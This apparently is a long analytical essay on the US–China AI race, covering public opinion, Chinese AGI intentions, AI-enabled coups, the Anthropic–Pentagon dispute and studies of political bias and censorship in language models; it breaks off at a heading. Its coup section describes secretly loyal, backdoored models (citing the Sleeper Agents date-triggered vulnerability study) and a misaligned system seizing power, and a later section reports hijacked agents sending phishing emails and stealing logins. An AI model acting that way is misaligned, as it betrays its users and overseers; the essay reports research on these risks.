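Most Americans still want safety rules after hearing the case against them. The Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against a proposal to test AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring and healthcare (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The opposing arguments, including that caution would hurt innovation, convinced 59–69% of respondents, but 79% still wanted the government to test these systems before anyone used them. Swartz reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules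 even if China might take the lead.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Americans were three times as likely to say that China was ahead as to say that the United States was, though most experts think the United States is ahead. If race talk has weakened American safety policy, it has probably done so mainly by persuading politicians and officials, since most voters want both a lead and safeguards.

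### Is China's government racing to AGI?

The Chinese government wants to be strong in AI, and has said so since its 2017 plan. But a country could do everything in that plan without trying to reach AGI first. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

China's main AI strategy, the "AI+ Initiative", supports this. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population, and Transformer notes that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but only promises to "explore development paths" towards it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, the kind of technology whose development Alexander said was not a race.

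The Chinese government's actions also suggest that it was not racing to build AGI. By May 2026 it had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require. Chinese companies were also spending far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

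Low spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want and Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called the chip shortage their major constraint. A government that wanted AGI but lacked chips might also emphasise efficient models and practical applications, so its policies would look much like those of a government that didn't want AGI.

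China's reaction to the H200, the Nvidia chip that Trump agreed to let it buy, is a partial test of whether its government believes it is in a desperate race. Chinese officials reportedly held up imports and told companies to buy the chips only when necessary, though they later seem to have approved some purchases. A government that believed the next few months would decide the world's future should have bought as many as it could. The restrictions fit better with a long competition in which China wants its own chip industry. The government had already summoned Nvidia in 2025 over a suspected hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied, and UTS (2025), an Australian university, expected a harder push for self-sufficiency. That push could also help a later attempt at AGI, because the United States couldn't cut off chips that China made itself.

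China has shown signs of greater ambition. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology", and a leading computer scientist wrote in the *People's Daily* that it was a "commanding height" in the competition between major powers. Amadori and colleagues cite a trillion-yuan AI investment plan from the state-owned Bank of China, and reports that the government told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. By October 2025, American journalists were reporting that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence.

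Most of these signs would also fit a government that wanted AI for growth, military strength and independence from American suppliers. The companies' ambitions are more specific, but chief executives don't set national policy. Chinese experts also disagree about what AGI would require. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, thinks it must be able to interact with the physical world, which a larger language model alone would not do.

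In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the real race to AGI was mostly between American companies. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This seems the best reading of the public evidence, although a secret programme could have escaped notice.

If China's government isn't racing, many American officials and executives have described it wrongly, but the critics' 2018 warning also looks weaker. They said such descriptions could provoke a race, and eight years later China still hasn't clearly joined one. The talk may need more time to have this effect, or Chinese leaders may pay less attention to American speeches than the critics feared.

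### Whether silence would help

Some evidence suggests that American language and policy have affected people in China. Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing others' development.

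The ambassador complained about what the United States did as well as what it said. The chip controls would have harmed Chinese companies even if no American had used the word "race". Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. If so, a government that toned down its speeches but kept the controls would remove only part of the provocation.

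Many people think the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Chinese leaders can see for themselves what AI does, so if American models become able to design weapons or disable foreign networks, China's army will want similar systems, however tactfully American officials describe them. A democratic government can't keep entirely quiet about such a threat, because it has to persuade the legislature to pay for better security.

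This is a good argument against expecting silence to end the competition, but it doesn't justify claiming that China is in a sprint to AGI when the evidence suggests otherwise. American officials could say that China competes hard in chips, exports and military AI without adding that the first country to reach AGI will rule the world. If the Chinese government believed that claim, it would have a reason to start a crash programme or even, as Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns, to act before the United States could win. Lawfare similarly accepts that American superiority in AI can be useful, but objects to treating a modest benefit as a reason to stop weighing the costs and benefits of regulation.

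Talk of a race has not ruled out diplomacy either. In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

### The missile gap

The United States has acted on a mistaken belief about a rival's progress before. According to Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, American policymakers began to fear in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

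The gap turned out to be in America's favour. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped the agencies reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably four, while the United States had dozens. Kennedy's government nevertheless built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its force later in the decade and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

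The false belief in a missile gap therefore helped justify a real American build-up, and the Soviet Union then responded. The American build-up continued after the belief had collapsed, perhaps because the air force, missile companies and politicians had committed themselves to it. But the belief did not create the Cold War, and Nikita Khrushchev also exaggerated, boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages to make his country look stronger than it was. The Soviet expansion had other causes, including the country's humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

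Satellites were able to correct the American mistake because it was about the number of missiles. Today they could show whether China is building an enormous data centre, but not whether its leaders mean to use it for superintelligence or for running factories.

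## Whether a winning democracy would stay democratic, 2025–2026

It is almost as hard to predict what American leaders would do with superintelligence as what Chinese leaders would do with it. The case for an American victory usually assumes that the United States would still be a democracy afterwards. Aschenbrenner, for example, trusted that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders would restrain a government AGI project. These restraints work largely because governments need many people to cooperate, and transformative AI could remove that need.

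### Why rulers need other people

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025. It said the lawmakers had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police were slow to follow orders.

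Civilians can refuse to cooperate, as soldiers can. Officials can leak documents or resign, workers can strike, and taxpayers can make a country very expensive to govern. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* suggests that industrialisation helped democracies flourish because countries needed educated, empowered citizens to use the new technology and stay competitive. AGI could reverse this by making those citizens unnecessary. Being needed gives people bargaining power, but it doesn't guarantee them a vote, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had educated workers too.

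### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The group might be a head of state and a few allies, military officers, or the executives of an AI company.

A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the president. Unless the developers had made the systems refuse illegal orders, the president could tell them to arrest the legislature. The systems' obedience might at first look like ordinary military discipline, since soldiers are supposed to follow orders. Automating part of the army might be enough for a coup, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. The president could also dismiss officials who objected and have AI do their work,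 whereas today a government that fires too many of its staff stops functioning.

Someone with access to an AI system's training, probably at an AI company, could make the system secretly loyal to them. It would behave normally until it had a chance to help that person. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If AI systems later design their own successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on, and that loyalty might eventually spread to AI systems throughout the armed forces.

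If AI speeds up AI research, one project could get far ahead, and its leaders could keep exclusive access to the best model. A handful of people, not necessarily public officials, would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone who might stop them had weaker AI. Aschenbrenner predicted a single national project, which would increase this danger because no rival American developer would have a comparable model.

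Nobody has carried out a coup using AI, and each method depends on a different forecast. A coup using openly loyal AI would require robots that can do much of the work of soldiers and police. A government would probably take years to buy them, which would give the legislature time to set rules. Secretly loyal AI could allow a faster coup with fewer conspirators, but a model that changes its behavior when it sees a certain date is far simpler than one that carries out a hidden plan for years without being noticed. Exclusive access to advanced AI and a national lead would both matter most if AI improves very quickly.

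A coup could also lead to loss of control. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

### How a race could concentrate power

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman similarly argued that a superintelligence able to give a state dominance abroad would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to restrain. Racing would make this worse, because the state would have to develop the system quickly and in secret, without consulting the public. They concluded that even a state that avoided war and kept control of its AI would probably undermine the liberal democracy it set out to defend.

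The argument that military dominance abroad would lead to power at home needs more support. The American armed forces could already defeat any group of Americans, but a president who wanted to use them that way would need many of the 1.3 million people on active duty to cooperate. AI that gives a country dominance over foreign armies therefore threatens its democracy mainly if the same AI also replaces the service members who could refuse such orders.

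The point about secrecy has better historical support. Most members of Congress who voted for the Manhattan Project's budget didn't know what it was for. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned about the bomb only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It used two of them on Japan, but did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union or any other country. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet government rejected the terms. The United States also stayed democratic. Congress gave a civilian commission control of the atomic programme, and Truman's party lost both houses of Congress in the 1946 elections.

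This is some evidence that a democracy can have a great military advantage without trying to rule the world. But the American advantage was far from decisive. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders may have held back partly because a war would have done their country so much damage.

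The precedent is even weaker evidence about domestic politics. An atomic bomb can't collect taxes or identify people planning a protest, so Truman needed as many soldiers, officials and workers as he would have without it. His restraint is no evidence of what a president would do with a technology that could replace those people.

### Losing influence without a coup

Democracy could also fade without anyone plotting against it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did more of the work, governments would get more of their revenue from AI and less from wages, so they would have less reason to care whether citizens were healthy, educated or satisfied. People could still vote, but organisations with more money and better AI would have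 more influence over what voters heard and what their representatives did.

Competition would push governments and companies along this path, as in the gradual loss of control that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described. Winning the race would reduce pressure from foreign competitors, but companies and agencies inside the winning country would still compete.

Oil states are a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing their people's work. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a longer period and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more autocratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and Nord and colleagues place it among the three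 most democratic countries in the world in 2025, with Saudi Arabia near the bottom. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government no longer depends much on taxing its people. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so it doesn't show whether democracy would survive if a government needed neither its people's taxes nor their work.

### AI surveillance under different governments

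Existing AI systems can show whether democracies already use the technology in authoritarian ways. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems:

| System | Where | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Tracking car number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud |
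| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Selecting military targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying people to investigate or detain |
| Sfera | Moscow | Facial recognition in the metro |

The researchers followed each system from the first idea to its current use, looking for features that help a government repress people or avoid accountability. They had expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. For example, police who search Flock's data must record a reason, but many of the reasons are too vague for an auditor to check. Federal agencies have also used informal sharing to get around state limits on the data. In Moscow, officials introduced facial recognition as a convenient way to pay for the metro, and by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

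The comparison shows that elections alone do not keep dangerous features out of surveillance systems. It doesn't show that regime type makes no difference, because Sania and colleagues looked only for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later research. They also chose systems that people had already investigated, many of them controversial, so the six are not a representative sample of government AI. They treated the systems as comparable regardless of how much harm each did, although Xinjiang's helps officials detain people on a mass scale.

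One difference does favour democracy. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck, the only one of the six systems that officials had formally dismantled, after audits found that it wrongly flagged more applications from people who weren't Dutch citizens. Carter and Carter also found that Huawei's technology increased repression in autocracies but not in democracies. Neither result covers AI that could replace the auditors, judges and officials who restrain governments.

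### The condition of American democracy

Those restraints are weakening in the United States, the country most likely to win. Nord and colleagues report that its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone the score fell by 24%, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. A decline of this size took over four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India under Narendra Modi.

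Congress's constraints on the president weakened much more than the courts' did. V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, its lowest level in over a century, while the measure for the judiciary fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but he then imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different law. Congress matters especially for AI because it would have to pass most of the rules that could prevent an AI-enabled coup.

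V-Dem still rated the 2024 elections free and fair. It reassesses elections only in election years, so the 2025 score doesn't reflect any later change in their quality. The index also depends heavily on experts' judgements. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose, showed little sign of a global decline in democracy, though they wrote before Trump's second term. Even a reader who thinks V-Dem is too harsh has reason not to take the strength of American institutions for granted.

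### Amodei's limits and the Pentagon

Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to win, has also warned about what they might do with AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he was most worried that the CCP might use AI to seize power, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies as risks. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence, with an absolute ban on mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own people. He thought fully autonomous weapons had legitimate uses but needed strict oversight, because a handful of people might be able to command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He also thought the US government might be able to record and analyse enormous numbers of conversations in public places without violating the constitution, so he suggested new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

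A dispute with the Pentagon soon tested two of these limits. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused.

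Trump and Hegseth responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for dangers such as spying and sabotage. They told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

The courts reached different conclusions about two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check", according to Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*.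 She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk noted.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate decision to exclude Claude from its systems. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thought it probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

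The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use AI within the law. Nobody elected Amodei, and Davidson and colleagues count AI executives among the people who might seize power. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and Amodei had just pointed out some gaps in the law. The government also did much more than switch suppliers.

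The dispute is evidence that American institutions still work. A company sued the president and won one of its two cases, with support from retired military officers, civil liberties groups, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. A Chinese company that defied the army would have little hope of winning in court.

The courts were slow, though. Lin's final ruling came more than five months after Anthropic sued, and if AI were improving as fast as supporters of racing expect, the race might be over before a court ruled. War also made the Washington court more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case, partly because it didn't want to manage the department's choice of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government that believed it was months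 from winning or losing a race to superintelligence could make the same argument more forcefully.

### Democracies can recover

Defenders of the regime claim can accept that democracies are corruptible and still argue that elections and courts make abuse less likely than under one-party rule, and easier to correct. A would-be dictator in a democracy has to get past opposition parties, judges, journalists and voters, while the leader of a one-party state has already removed most of these obstacles.

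Recent history gives this argument some support. Nord and colleagues identify ten countries that are becoming more democratic after a period of decline. In five of them, including Poland and Brazil, the recovery began before democracy had broken down. Poland's decline began in 2015 under the Law and Justice party, which voters removed from government in 2023. But 44 countries are becoming less democratic, and Poland still has not returned to its 2015 level of democracy.

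Recovery also depends on the government leaving office when it loses an election. Officials have to count the votes honestly, and soldiers have to accept the result. A democracy's advantage is therefore greatest before AI has replaced many of these officials and soldiers, and a country would have to put safeguards in place during that period.

### What safeguards could prevent

Different safeguards would block different routes to dictatorship:

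| Safeguard | What it would block |
|---|---|
| Government AI refuses orders to break the constitution, even from the president | A coup by openly loyal systems |
| Independent inspectors examine models, training data and development records | Secret loyalties |
| The armed forces use systems from several developers | One hidden loyalty spreading through the whole army |
| Congress, the courts and outside experts get access to the strongest models | A small group having the only advanced AI |
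| Drone forces require many human operators who can refuse orders | A few people commanding an army alone |
| The law limits AI analysis of public and purchased data about citizens | Mass surveillance through legal gaps |
| The government may not blacklist a company for refusing contract terms | Officials forcing developers to remove limits |
| Citizens receive a guaranteed share of the income from AI | Some of the gradual loss of economic power |

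The first four are close to what Davidson and colleagues recommended. Congress has considered one of the others. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence spending bill would stop the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

Several of these safeguards have drawbacks that a government in a race would be reluctant to accept. Giving more people access to the strongest models creates more opportunities for Chinese spies. Requiring human operators could make a drone force slower than an enemy's. A system that refuses illegal orders has to judge which orders are illegal, and might refuse a legitimate one in a war. It would also need to refuse without taking power itself, so this safeguard depends on solving at least part of the alignment problem.

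### How the doubt changes the case for racing

The earlier break-even calculation assumed that a winning democracy would stay democratic. It favoured racing only if an autocratic win was worth less than about 0.31, on a scale from 0 (losing control of AI) to 1 (a democratic win). Suppose instead that the winning democracy has a 70% chance of staying democratic, which is still worth 1, and a 30% chance of becoming a dictatorship, which is worth the same as an autocratic win, *v*. A democratic win is then worth 0.7 + 0.3*v* on average. Racing still makes a democratic win 9 percentage points more likely and an autocratic win 29 points less likely, so it gains 0.09 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) and loses 0.29*v*. Racing is therefore better only if *v* is below about 0.24.

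| Chance that the winner stays democratic | Racing is better if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.12 |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how doubt about American democracy weakens the case for racing without removing it, because even an unreliable democracy offers some chance of a good result. Someone who puts *v* at 0.1 would still race at 30%, while someone who puts it at 0.3 would not race even at 90%.

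The table also assumes that racing doesn't affect whether the winner stays democratic. Katzke and Futerman think it does, because a race requires speed and secrecy. If the chance of the winner staying democratic were 80% without racing and 70% with it, racing would be worth it only if *v* were below about 0.04. If racing lowered that chance from 90% to 70%, it would be worth it only for someone who thought an autocratic win was worse than losing control of AI.

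A supporter of racing could argue the opposite: falling behind China might frighten Americans into giving the president emergency powers, while a secure lead would let them keep the usual checks on the presidency. If racing raised the chance of staying democratic from 60% to 70%, the limit on *v* would rise to about 0.37. This argument is more plausible if the lead comes from export controls and better security than if it comes from a secret crash programme.

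## Whether AI systems carry the values of the state they come from, 2025–2026

A democracy could require its military AI to refuse illegal orders, so an AI system would not necessarily do everything its government wants. Some supporters of an American lead expect AI to get its politics from the country where it is built. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, said that America needed leading open models "founded on American values".

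If AI systems carry the values of the state they come from, a Chinese system would favour the CCP's politics even if a company in Brazil were running it. Most of the regime claim is based on a different idea, that a state decides how to use the AI it controls. That argument needs no assumption about the AI's values, because a dictator could use a politically neutral system to track dissidents.

Whether models absorb the politics of the country that built them matters when they cross borders. If they do, a stolen American model might serve the CCP less well than a Chinese one would, and a country that downloaded a Chinese model would import some of China's politics with it. If only the user's politics matter, the stolen model would serve the CCP just as well.

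### How politics could get into a model

A language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. If a government controls the newspapers and deletes criticism, much of the text in its language will favor that government. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Both stages change the model's weights, so every copy of the model has their effects. Whoever runs the model can also give it standing instructions or add a separate filter that blocks certain questions and answers, but these affect only that service.

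Chinese law applies to all of these stages. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the government's 2023 rules, which require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The rules ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content, and many must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public.

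*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, explains how the assessment works. A developer submits 2,000 test questions, and its model must either refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. But developers probably write the harmless questions themselves, so they can pass while refusing far more than the law requires. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

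The United States has a much narrower rule. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that developers should keep out of their models' answers. The order applies only to government purchases, so companies can still sell the public a model with any politics. But officials decide what counts as neutral, so a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to move its model towards the administration's views.

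### Country and language

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from eight countries. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. They avoided political questionnaires because small differences in wording can change a model's answers.

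Chinese models answering in Chinese were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders than American models answering in English were. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. This comparison combines the effects of the model's country and the language it answered in, but Buyl and colleagues found that each made a difference by itself.

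They also found large differences within countries. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. In China, Baidu's model was closer to the government's outlook than Alibaba's, perhaps because Alibaba wanted international customers. The models date from 2024 and their political leanings may have changed since, but it is hard to say which of the American ones had "American values".

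Language matters partly because governments produce much of the available text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. In 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of that part, they found passages that closely matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political keywords, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so developers couldn't remove most of them just by blocking those sites.

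The researchers then gave an American model, Meta's Llama 2 13B, extra training on this kind of text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China "a democratic country". Extra training on other Chinese text also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less.

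Commercial models show the pattern we would expect from this experiment. When Waight and colleagues put the same questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. The raters didn't know which language each answer came from, and on other subjects they split about evenly. When an AI did the rating, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o's answers and 88% for Claude Opus's. Among 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, the governments of those with less press freedom got more favourable answers in the local language.

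Writing in a country's own language might be patriotic without help from the state, so the comparison between countries can't prove that media control is the cause. The training experiment is better evidence of cause, but it used Llama 2 13B, a small and old model. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, has since repeated the audits on current models, and every one was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. He also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages.

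The problem may be worse in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a people the Chinese government has detained en masse. An American model trained on the open web will therefore pick up some of the CCP's messages, even if no Chinese official asks its developer to include them.

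### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Refusals depend more on where the developer is. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–3% |

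Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap narrowed on less sensitive topics, so it probably doesn't come from Chinese models being less capable. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also came from a university, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals. A plausible way to reconcile their results with Waight and colleagues' is that refusals come mostly from fine-tuning and filters, which the developer chooses, while a model's tone depends more on the text available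 in each language.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which let researchers see some of what it left out of its answers. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it in Chinese about 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. In 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning was on topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. This happened with none of the 20 comparison topics. The answers tended to omit references to transparency, accountability and civic mobilisation. Counting keywords is crude, since an answer can discuss a topic in other words, but the results suggest that the model had often learned not to repeat facts it had picked up in training.

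*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) supports this reading. All the models in one of its comparisons detected politically sensitive content, but they responded to it very differently. Asking the question in another language changed a model's response but not what it detected.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Versions of each request differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China than when it was in the United States or an invented country. Refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it opposed the government, and the models often refused to help organise even rallies supporting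 the government. China's internet censors have similarly tolerated many complaints while deleting posts that might bring people together.

A broader comparison was inconclusive. Chinese models were more cautious than American ones, and the gap was 18 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But Liu and colleagues calculated that chance could easily produce this 18-point difference with so few models, and the difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

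Censorship can also spread to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 CEIAS put 40 questions about each of 37 places to four newer Chinese models. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 was soon praising the leadership of the CCP. On the ten topics that produced the most answers like this, the share in which Chinese government messaging displaced much of the answer was:

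| Model | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

These models all come from companies under the same law, so the law leaves developers a lot of freedom, though it seems to leave much less on Taiwan. Qwen inserted official messaging into nearly all of its answers about the island, and answered a question about Taiwanese food by saying that Taiwan belongs to China. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used Claude to score the answers. It also reached the models through a service that may route questions to providers with their own instructions, so another user might get different results.

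### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) puts them at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, and 2–3% for the American models.

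Language made an even bigger difference to the next Chinese model CAISI examined. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since evaluating DeepSeek, so the two models' percentages aren't comparable.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from its user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was also far easier than the American models to trick into helping with plainly malicious requests.

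These results measure DeepSeek's safeguards. A model that obeys anyone who knows the right trick is dangerous, but it isn't especially loyal to the CCP, and a dictator would have good reason not to trust it. The evaluators also had an interest in the outcome, since they were carrying out Trump's AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary announced their findings with the words "American AI dominates". Still, their political results agree with those of independent researchers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capabilities and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had improved its safeguards.

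### Democratic and authoritarian leanings

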